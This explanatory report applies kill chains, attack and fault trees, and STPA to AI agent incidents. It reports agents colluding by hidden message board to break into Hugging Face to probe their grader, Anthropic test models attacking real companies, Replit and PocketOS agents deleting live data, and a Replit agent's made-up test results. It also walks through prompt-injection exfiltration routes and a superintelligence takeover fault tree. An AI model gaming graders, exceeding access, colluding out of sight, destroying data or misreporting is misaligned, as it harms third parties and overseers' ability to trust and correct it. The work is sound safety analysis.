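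The agents were trying to find out how OpenAI would grade the test. They had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and it led them to believe that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Using that flaw was impossible for many tasks. They hoped Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts that would show how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, while 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records.

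OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make that check. The agents could have submitted their calculated flags at the start and passed.

| Kill chain stage | What happened at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | One agent identified a restricted dataset that might help, and another found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet |
| Weaponization | An agent built a malicious dataset |
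| Delivery | Agents uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face |
| Exploitation | Hugging Face's servers disclosed secrets and, later that day, ran the agents' commands |
| Installation | Agents placed a small program on a server as a foothold |
| Command and control | Agents directed the attack from a test environment they had taken over on another cloud service |
| Actions on objectives | Agents read five customer datasets that seemed related to such tests, copied private code and looked for information about the grader |

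Every row has an entry, as in the espionage campaign, and most of the entries would help a defender. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's technical timeline, which draws on about 17,600 recovered actions and describes "a standard escalation shape". The security company Elastic matched each stage to detection rules that its customers could already switch on.

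There was also time to respond. The servers first leaked secrets early on Saturday 11 July, and the agents had spread widely by early Sunday. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

The chain is less accurate about what stopped the attack. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face revoked the agents' access. Revoking access also didn't remove the cause of the attack, and from 13 to 19 July agents went back to attacking OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster there.

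### Before the first stage

The table begins around 9 July, when an agent starts to focus on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the causes to May.

Some of the causes lay in training. An internal OpenAI research model drove most of the attack. During one of its training runs, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to do similar things in the July tests. OpenAI also believes that agents learned to communicate on tasks where it had allowed them to, and then did so on tasks where it hadn't.

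The test made this worse by giving agents no good way to stop. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible. But ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to attack in the intended way, so many agents could succeed only by cheating.

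The isolation also failed. Agents had been leaving each other messages in the shared software service since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, but the leaders of the response didn't know that a message board existed or why it mattered. Tests resumed, and the agents had a new board within about a day.

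OpenAI had also run these tests without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products, including the monitors that read models' reasoning. In a later experiment, models tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often when OpenAI gave them ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

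OpenAI had two real chances to intervene, in late May and on 5 July, both before the events in the first row of the table.

### Good description, poor explanation

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before anyone had told it who was responsible. The disclosure correctly describes the phases of the attack: the malicious dataset, the escalation, the stolen credentials and the movement between systems. Hugging Face also guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its restrictions broken or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The technical timeline published eleven days later named OpenAI's test but still described a single agent trying to steal the solutions. The later investigation found about 700 agents, most of them focused more on the grader.

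OpenAI's staff learned that OpenAI was responsible only when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that it had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

Staged models seem to describe the steps of such an attack well but explain poorly why it happened. One objection is that they were never meant to explain an attacker's motives. Nobody faults the kill chain for leaving out why a foreign government wants missile secrets, since the company under attack can't do anything about that. Hugging Face was in the same position. It could close the hole, rebuild its servers and replace its credentials without knowing whether the intruder was a spy or an AI system taking a badly designed test.

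OpenAI's position was different because it had trained these attackers and given them their task, so it could change their motives. Several of its remedies do this. It is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Neither remedy would appear in a list of defences against the seven stages, although better isolation and monitoring would. The security company Sophos called the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story". That description is closer to what OpenAI needed to know, but it leaves out the impossible tasks.

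A staged model is therefore a reasonable choice for the victim of such an attack, but a developer that uses one as its main method will start its investigation from too late a point in the sequence of events.

### Nine agents and a missed diagnosis

Agents can also fail together without breaking into anything. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team used the same model. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

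In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

The program couldn't both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

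Judging by their programs, teams gave less weight to patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

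Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and so less likely to discover that it would let patients die. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the gap fell to about 4 points, a reduction of 84%.

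That adjustment can't prove what caused the gap, and an AI model labelled the behaviours. On the news task, those behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Changing how the teams worked gave better evidence. Giving the agents a group chat or having them review each other's code didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification. All the models were Claude models, and the researchers chose both programming tasks because earlier work had found a gap on them.

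The kill chain has no stage for this failure because it lists actions, and the main problem here was an omission. Nobody ran the finished program and acted on the result. All eight coders could still have completed their assignments correctly.

The sepsis teams and the Hugging Face agents also failed in nearly opposite ways. The sepsis coders stuck to their own assignments when somebody needed to look beyond them. In July, the Hugging Face agents abandoned theirs to help the group, and some risked failing their own task to do it. Telling every agent to stay strictly within its task might have protected Hugging Face but would probably have made the sepsis program worse.

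### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

A single agent can break into a real company without encouragement from others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such cases in July. In September Anthropic added a fourth and published an assessment of how the models behaved. The incidents involved four Claude models and seven test runs, each with one agent. The instructions described a fictional target and stated that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected.

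Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. The September assessment retracts that description and attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this of 1% of them.

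Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. When Claude was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real network led it to acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about as often as before, in around 45% of runs. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route.

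The other models had different reasons for continuing. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional company. An internal research model tested its surroundings at length and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it continued.

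Anthropic found no attempt to hide what had happened, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It is assessing its own products here, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### Is a misaligned model an adversary?

Defenders of staged models can reply that a misaligned model is a new kind of adversary, and that the kill chain fits the Hugging Face attack once the analyst treats the agents as the attacker.

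The agents wanted access to Hugging Face, and many knew that they weren't supposed to have it. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them reasoned. They divided up the work, shared tools and kept going for days. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

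Accepting the reply changes the answer for only the first of the six assumptions, that there is an adversary with a goal. Whatever we call the agents at Hugging Face, they crossed a boundary, left traces, took long enough for somebody to respond, and reused their methods. Calling them adversaries also doesn't make each step necessary. Hundreds of agents were trying different routes at the same time, so blocking one route might only have sent them to another.

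Anthropic's incidents are harder to fit. Opus 4.7 sought access to a real company but treated that access as authorized, which is closer to a mistake than a deliberate break-in. Mythos 5 looks worse, but a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task could stop it, which would hardly have worked on the intruders Lockheed Martin faced in 2009. When Anthropic inserted this reminder, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder came last in its context, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

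The reply doesn't work for the other two cases in this group. The sepsis coders weren't trying to hurt patients or break into any system. GPT-4o produced the kind of answers its training had rewarded, and the people who set those rewards didn't want sycophancy.

It is still sensible to design a test environment on the assumption that models may be adversaries. Engineers can isolate agents without settling what they intend, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But it is a problem when an investigator treats this assumption as a finding. If the agents are the attacker, OpenAI looks like another victim, because the agents broke into its systems too.

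Schneier instead asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from the lab. A charge might well fail if prosecutors had to prove that somebody at OpenAI intended the break-in. In an incident record, it is safest to write that AI agents sought the access and no person ordered it, and then to name who trained the agents, who set their task and who was responsible for keeping them isolated.

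## Building attack trees and fault trees

The Replit deletion required a destructive command, access to live data and the absence of any check that could stop the command. These conditions held at the same time, so a list of stages described them badly. A tree diagram can show them without putting them in order. It starts with one outcome at the top, called the root, and branches down into the events and conditions that could cause it.

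Attack trees and fault trees join their branches with the same two gates. Under an AND gate, everything has to happen for the event above to happen. Under an OR gate, one thing is enough. If the events are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula is one minus the chance that none of the events happens. Two independent events with a 50% chance each give 25% under an AND gate and 75% under an OR gate. If one event affects the other, the AND formula in Jahanian's *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) multiplies the chance of one event by the chance of the other given that the first has happened.

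The root of an attack tree is an attacker's goal, such as reading a confidential file, while the root of a fault tree is an unwanted event, such as the loss of a live database, whether or not anyone intended it.

A kill chain is an attack tree with a single AND gate and seven branches, which is why the chance of success worked out to 1 in 128. Suppose an analyst puts an OR gate above it and adds a second route, a dishonest employee who succeeds half the time. If the outsider and the employee both try, the chance of a theft rises from 0.8% to just over 50%, and better defences against the seven stages would hardly reduce it.

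### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses a safe as its example. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange a faulty installation. Learning the combination has its own branches. One of them, eavesdropping, has an AND gate because the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

The analyst gives each of the lowest branches a cost and works upwards. An OR gate costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND gate costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to another method.

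The same method works for a data leak through an AI assistant. The costs here are invented.

**Goal: read a confidential file through a company's AI assistant (OR)**

- Log in as an employee and ask for the file: $2,000
- Bribe an employee to ask for it: $10,000
- Plant instructions for the assistant (AND)
  - Get the instructions in front of the assistant (OR)
    - Send an email: $100
    - Edit a web page that the assistant will read: $400
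  - Get the contents of the file out (OR)
    - Make the assistant email them: $500
    - Make the assistant display an image whose web address contains them: $3,000

The cheapest attack is to plant instructions by email and have the assistant email the file out, which costs $600. If the company stops the assistant from emailing outsiders, planting instructions costs at least $3,100, so logging in as an employee becomes the cheapest attack, at $2,000. If the company then adds a login check that raises this to $6,000, the cheapest attack is the one with the image, at $3,100. Together, the two controls make the attack about five times as expensive but don't prevent it.

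A staged model would describe one of these routes at a time. The tree covers six: the login, the bribe, and four combinations of a way in and a way out.

The tree also leaves out the order of an attack's steps. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), define an attack as a collection of components and deliberately ignore their timing and causal links. An analyst can record that an attack needs both a planted instruction and a way to send the data out without deciding which the attacker prepares first. Order matters in some attacks, and Mantel and Probst (2019) mention later variants with a gate for steps that must happen in sequence. They also mention variants that include defences.

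Mauw and Oostdijk also worked out when an analyst can safely calculate from the bottom of a tree upwards. This works for finding the cheapest attack, because trees that describe the same attacks always give the same answer. It doesn't work for the cost of defending against every attack, which can change with how the tree is drawn. Suppose that screening incoming email costs $5,000, blocking outgoing email $3,000 and blocking images $4,000, and that attackers need incoming email plus either outgoing email or images. If the analyst draws outgoing email and images under one OR gate, the calculation gives $5,000, the price of screening incoming email. If the analyst draws two complete attacks side by side, the calculation adds the cheapest defence against each and gives $7,000. Both trees describe the same attacks, and $5,000 is correct because screening incoming email stops both. A budget request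 based on an attack tree should therefore list the controls and the attacks each one stops, instead of relying on a total at the root.

Attack trees represent the Arup fraud, in which the extra step of a video call probably helped the criminals, better than a chain does. The analyst can put "a message alone" and "a message followed by a video call" under an OR gate as two ways of convincing the employee, and adding a branch to an OR gate never makes the goal harder to reach.

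Analysing an attack tree requires assumptions about an attacker. Schneier stresses that the analyst has to know the attacker's skills, money and appetite for risk, because bored graduate students are unlikely to try blackmail, while organised criminals might. In the Replit case, there was no attacker to assess. Letting the agent keep working was the cheapest way to delete Lemkin's database, since it cost nothing, but that doesn't explain why the deletion happened.

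### Attack trees for OpenClaw

Detailed attack trees for AI systems seem scarce. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) drew a set for OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE also investigated. They imagined a developer who runs a booking platform alone and uses the agent to read customer emails, run commands and query the live database. In one tree, a customer with little technical skill tries to steal other customers' personal details by sending a support email with hidden instructions.

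An AND gate joins this attack's two objectives, controlling the agent's behaviour and getting the data out. The data can leave by several routes, including a command-line tool, an email, and an image address that the developer's chat app loads automatically, much as in EchoLeak. Van hamme and colleagues rate likelihoods as low, moderate or high. An OR gate takes the highest rating among its branches and an AND gate takes the lowest. Combining the resulting likelihood with impact gives a risk score from 1 to 9.

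With OpenClaw's default settings, the score is 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access leaves the score at 9, because the tools that send emails and chat messages run outside the sandbox. The score falls to 3 once the developer also limits whom the agent can email and removes data-carrying links from its replies. The hidden instructions remain just as likely to work, since reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job.

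A reviewer using a staged model could easily have accepted the sandbox as the defence against data theft. The tree lists each route by which data could leave separately, so the reviewer can see which are still open.

The scores are the researchers' judgements, and a tree contains only the routes that somebody thought of. Taking the highest rating at an OR gate can also understate the risk. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of success and the attacker tries them all, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate such combinations, and recommend examining all the feasible routes as well as the easiest one.

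### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Engineers first used fault trees in 1961, to study possible faults in a missile launch control system. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied them to nuclear power on a large scale, along with event trees, which work forwards from an initial event to its possible outcomes.

An analyst can build a fault tree in five steps:

1. Define the unwanted event precisely enough that people can agree whether it has happened.
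2. Write down its immediate causes and join them with an AND or an OR gate.
3. Repeat this for each cause until the remaining events need no further explanation. These are the basic events.
4. Find the minimal cut sets.
5. Estimate the probabilities of the basic events, check whether any of them share a cause, and calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the unwanted event. It is minimal if removing any event from the group leaves the rest unable to cause the unwanted event. A minimal cut set with only one event is a single point of failure.

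Jahanian describes a simple way to find minimal cut sets. The analyst starts a table with the unwanted event and keeps replacing gates with their inputs. Inputs to an AND gate go in the same row, and inputs to an OR gate go in separate rows. When only basic events are left, each row is a cut set, and the analyst deletes any row that contains all the events of a shorter one.

His example is an industrial safety system with two ways of detecting a hazard and two valves for containing it. It fails if both detection paths fail or if both valves fail. The tree has seven minimal cut sets, each with two members, so no single fault can disable the system. But the pair of valves accounts for about 95% of the estimated chance of failure, so spending the maintenance budget on better sensors would achieve very little.

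Analysts treat each minimal cut set as a potential root cause, according to *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026). This is useful when people disagree about whether to blame an AI agent or its permissions, because the root cause can be a combination of the two.

### The Replit deletion as a fault tree

Suppose the unwanted event is that a coding agent's command destroys a customer's live data. The probabilities below are illustrative.

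| Basic event | Illustrative chance per session |
|---|---|
| The agent issues a destructive command | 0.001 |
| The agent has access to live data | 0.5 |
| No approval step stops the command | 0.2 |

All three have to be true, so they go under one AND gate and form the only minimal cut set. If they are independent, the chance of a loss in one session is:

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0001

Over 10,000 independent sessions, the chance of at least one loss is:

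1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A 1 in 10,000 risk of data loss per session may seem acceptable to a customer, but a company running many sessions should expect to lose some customers' data.

Every row here describes something that contributed to the loss and suggests a control, whereas the kill chain table for this case had three empty rows and several filled with ordinary work. Replit acted on the second row when it separated development from live databases. If that reduced the chance of access from 0.5 to 0.01, the chance of a loss in 10,000 sessions would fall from 63% to about 2%. Making destructive commands 50 times rarer would help just as much, but changing a permission is usually easier than changing a model's judgement.

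These averages would have understated Lemkin's risk. His agent already had access to the live database, and his freeze was only an instruction in a chat. Because both conditions were already met, his risk was 0.001 per session, ten times the average.

The tree can also account for recovery. To model permanent data loss, the analyst would add a fourth basic event, that no usable backup exists. If that event has an illustrative probability of 0.05, the chance of permanent loss in 10,000 sessions falls to about 5%. The fourth event did not occur in Lemkin's case, because a rollback saved his data. The PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database, so multiplying by 0.05 would have been a mistake there.

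### When one setting opens two gaps

Each new condition under an AND gate makes a system look safer, because it multiplies the risk by a number below one. The calculation goes wrong if the conditions have a common cause. Imagine that the coding service has a "fast mode" that connects the agent to live data and also turns off approval. Customers use it in half of all sessions, and there is no other way for the agent to reach live data. Approval is then missing whenever the agent has access, so the chance of a loss is:

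0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

This is five times the original estimate, and it raises the chance of a loss in 10,000 sessions from 63% to over 99%.

The risk increases partly because approval is missing in at least half of sessions instead of a fifth. If approval were missing in only a fifth of sessions, but all of those sessions also had access to live data, the risk would be 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, twice the original. An analyst who suspects a common cause therefore needs to know how often the gaps occur together, as well as how often each occurs.

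The AWS outage involving Kiro may be a real example. If the agent avoided a second person's approval by inheriting an engineer's access, a single decision about permissions created both gaps.

An analyst can correct this by drawing the common cause as a separate event and connecting it to both branches. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) explains that a fault tree need not be a tree in the mathematical sense, because branches can share events. In the fast-mode example, the approval step no longer counts as a separate safeguard, and the minimal cut set shrinks from three members to two: a destructive command and the setting.

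Even if nobody knows how the conditions are related, a cut set can't be more likely than its least likely member, so the risk in the Replit tree is at most 0.001 per session, ten times the independent estimate. Van hamme and colleagues' rule of taking the lowest rating at an AND gate applies the same limit to ratings given in words, which makes it conservative at that gate.

Sessions can share causes as well, because many of them use the same model. Suppose that nine out of ten model releases never cause a loss, while the tenth causes one in every 1,000 sessions. The average chance of a loss per session is still 0.0001, but the chance of any loss in 10,000 sessions on a given release drops from 63% to about 10%. When losses occur, there will be about ten of them, and a company that plans for one loss at a time would be unprepared.

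### Attacks and accidents in one tree

An attacker could destroy the same database by planting instructions that make the agent delete it. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) combines the two kinds of tree so that one diagram covers both malicious acts and unintentional failures. The method is meant for systems such as power plants, medical devices and data centres, and it estimates the likelihood, cost and impact of a disruption.

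In the Replit tree, the analyst would put an OR gate above two causes of a destructive command: a mistake by the agent, with a probability of 0.001 per session, and an instruction planted by an attacker, with an illustrative probability of 0.0005. Access and approval stay the same, and the total risk is about 0.00015. The combined tree shows that separating the databases protects against both causes. If a safety team and a security team used separate diagrams, each might decide that the change wasn't worth the money.

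However, attackers who can tell which sessions have live access and no approval will plant instructions only in those. Their part of the risk then rises from 0.00005 to 0.0005, and the total becomes about 0.0006, four times the combined estimate. It is reasonable to treat missing controls as random for accidents, but not for attacks by someone who can look for the gaps.

Rating attacks and accidental failures in the same tree is also difficult in practice. Steiner and Liggesmeyer note that analysts can rate accidental failures with probabilities, but that a simple scale such as low, medium and high makes more sense for attacks. They propose a way to use both kinds of rating in one tree. Evidence from practice is thin, and a survey of joint safety and security models by Nicoletti, Peppelman and colleagues (2021) found that large case studies of how the two interact were still missing. Pekaric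 and colleagues (2026) still use attack-fault trees to model safety and security together. For an AI agent, a combined tree is worth drawing to find controls that work against both attacks and accidental failures, but the overall rating calculated from it is less reliable than its structure.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Researchers have also drawn fault trees for disasters that have never happened. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, consider an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, and then causes a global catastrophe. In their tree, the catastrophe happens if the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity and its actions are unsafe. Each of these two events requires three conditions, so all six must hold for the catastrophe to happen.

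| The AI gains a decisive advantage | Its actions are unsafe |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce superintelligence | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| Someone builds an AI that can improve itself | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters the AI |

At this level the tree resembles a kill chain, because preventing any one condition prevents the catastrophe. Further down it has many OR gates. For example, the self-improving AI could have a new design or emulate a human brain, and containment could fail in a fast or a slow takeoff. Barrett and Baum also attach possible interventions, such as review boards for risky research, to the branches.

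Barrett and Baum were unsure about some of the gates as well as the probabilities, and they label such gates "AND/OR?". One part of the tree covers four kinds of measure that developers could build in before the AI starts to improve itself, including safe goals and goals that stay stable. If any one measure is enough, the protection fails only when all four fail, which calls for an AND gate. If all four are needed, the protection fails when any one does, which calls for an OR gate. Suppose each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing. The protection then fails 6% of the time with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate, and better estimates for the individual measures wouldn't settle which gate is right.

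Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. Their tree is best read as a map of one much-discussed scenario, and they acknowledge that other AI scenarios could also do great harm.

Later researchers have borrowed from fault trees but have not adopted them as their standard method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a 2025 method by Wisakanto and colleagues that works forwards from an AI system's capabilities and backwards from possible harms, much as nuclear engineers combine event trees and fault trees. The method produces broad bands of risk instead of single probabilities. The paper still lists the connections between risks as an open problem.

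*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on which type of diagram suits which AI risk. It also reports that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. The number of pairs that could be connected grows quickly, from 10 among five inputs to 15 among Barrett and Baum's six conditions and 45 among ten inputs. A Bayesian network, a diagram that gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes, can represent such connections, but someone has to estimate the extra probabilities.

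### Does something have to break?

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using fault trees to analyse the risk of losing control of AI coding agents inside the companies that develop them. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop what AI systems do in time to prevent serious harm. The researchers argue that fault trees trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and so miss hazards that come from interactions. They add that fault trees assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

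This is too strict as a description of what a fault tree can contain. A basic event can be any event or condition, including behaviour that everyone allowed. In the Replit tree, the database carried out a valid command from an agent with permission to send it, and no part broke. Barrett and Baum's tree includes a condition about what is possible at all. Jahanian, writing for conventional safety engineers, describes assigning fixed probabilities to "enabling conditions", under which other events can lead to the accident.

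One of Van hamme and colleagues' trees describes an accident with no attacker. A developer asks OpenClaw, an AI agent, to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent leaves the word "unpaid" out of its database command and cancels the paid ones too. The tree treats the mistaken command and its execution as separate events joined by an AND gate. The risk score is 6, and it falls to 3 if the agent can only read the database. The 6 may be too high, since it uses the impact rating for deliberate corruption. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental corruption as less serious, which would give a 4 in their scoring table. Whichever score is right, the example shows that a fault tree can describe an accident in which every component did what it was built to do.

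The objection about triggers applies better to event trees, which begin with a triggering event. A fault tree can be built from conditions that are true together, without a trigger, but it requires a clear line between the unwanted event happening and not happening. If engineers check an agent's code a little less carefully each month, the analyst has to decide when "human review is ineffective" becomes true.

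Interactions between changes are harder to handle, as the GPT-4o update shows. In the earlier invented numbers for its training, training favored flattery once user approval carried more than 0.4 of the total weight. If three changes each add 0.25 to user approval's share, any two are enough, and the tree has three minimal cut sets, one for each pair. So a fault tree can represent an interaction between changes that are harmless on their own. But if ten changes each add 0.09, any five are enough, and the tree has 252 minimal cut sets. Stating the 0.4 threshold in a sentence would be more useful than drawing that tree.

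OpenAI would have needed to know the weights and the threshold before the release to draw even the small version of the tree, and with that knowledge it could have seen the problem without one. One part of Carlucci and colleagues' objection therefore still holds. Analysts can add almost any unsafe interaction to a fault tree once they have thought of it, but the method does little to help them think of it. Someone who starts by asking what could fail will probably list a broken monitor long before a working monitor whose warning arrives after the agent has finished.

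## Running an STPA hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding problems such as a monitor that works but warns too late. The analyst maps who gives commands to whom and what information comes back, then works out how each command could lead to harm, rather than listing parts that could break.

### An accident with nothing broken

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the early 2000s. In this model, a controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a process and gets feedback on the results. An accident happens when the commands don't keep the process within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works.

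The STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the lander touched down. Sensors on the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal for such sensors, but the software's requirements didn't include it. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

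In STAMP, a controller has a process model, which represents the process it controls, and a control algorithm, which determines its commands. The lander's control algorithm was right, since engines should stop after a landing, but its process model wrongly indicated a landing while the spacecraft was still in the air.

STAMP also covers broken parts and chains of events, so an analyst can use it for an intrusion as well as an accident. STPA is meant for use before anything has gone wrong. A related method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), uses the same kind of diagram to analyze accidents that have already happened. The Replit deletion and the GPT-4o update are both in the past, so any STPA of them benefits from hindsight. It can show how the method works, but not that an analyst would have found the same problems in advance.

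### Step 1: losses and hazards

The analyst starts with losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. For Replit's service there might be three:

- L-1: A customer loses data.
- L-2: A customer loses working time or money.
- L-3: Replit loses its customers' trust.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. It has to be something the designers can prevent. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not. Two hazards are enough for a short analysis of Replit:

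- H-1: Live data is open to changes that the customer has not approved. [L-1, L-3]
- H-2: The customer's application depends on live data that is missing or wrong. [L-1, L-2, L-3]

"The agent misreads a query" doesn't belong on the list of hazards because it names one component and one cause, and an analyst who starts there can easily overlook the others. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list is supposed to define what unsafe means.

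Hazard H-1 existed in Jason Lemkin's project days before the deletion, so anyone looking for it could have found it then.

The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint. For H-1, live data must not be open to changes that the customer hasn't approved. A second constraint requires the service to detect any such change that still happens and restore the data. Neither constraint specifies a solution. Replit later separated development databases from live ones, but a customer-controlled lock could also have satisfied the first constraint.

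### Step 2: the control structure

Next the analyst draws the control structure, with each controller above whatever it controls. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. The table below shows a rough control structure for the Replit case, based on published accounts.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's staff | The agent | Permissions, instructions, documents | Not public |
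| Lemkin | The agent | Tasks, the freeze | The agent's messages and test reports |
| Lemkin | The database, through Replit's snapshots | Rollback | Unclear; the agent told him that a rollback was impossible |
| The agent | The database | Adding, changing and deleting data | Query results |

Two flaws are already visible at this stage of the analysis. Lemkin's freeze reached only the agent, because a rollback was the only command he could send without going through it. He also relied on the agent for much of what he knew about his project, although it had already given him made-up test results.

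Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that the instructions shown in the diagram are obeyed. An arrow for the freeze means only that Lemkin could send the instruction. In the next two steps, the analyst considers whether the agent follows it.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is given, withheld, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time. The analyst checks every command in the control structure for these four types.

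| Type | Example from the Replit case | Hazard | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Lemkin doesn't order a rollback after the deletion, although a usable snapshot exists | H-2 | Nearly |
| Given | The agent deletes live records during a freeze | H-2 | Yes |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Lemkin orders the rollback only after entering new data, which it erases | H-2 | No sign of it |
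| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Replit leaves the agent's access to live data in place after the freeze begins | H-1 | Yes |

Every entry needs a context, because few commands are always harmful. Deleting records from a test copy would have been harmless. The context must also describe the actual situation. "During a freeze" qualifies, but "when the agent wrongly believes the database is empty" is a possible cause of the action, so it belongs in step 4.

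An entry stays in the table even when a safeguard exists. The agent's deletion is still listed even though Lemkin could roll it back, because STPA is a worst-case method and the backup might be gone, as it was at PocketOS.

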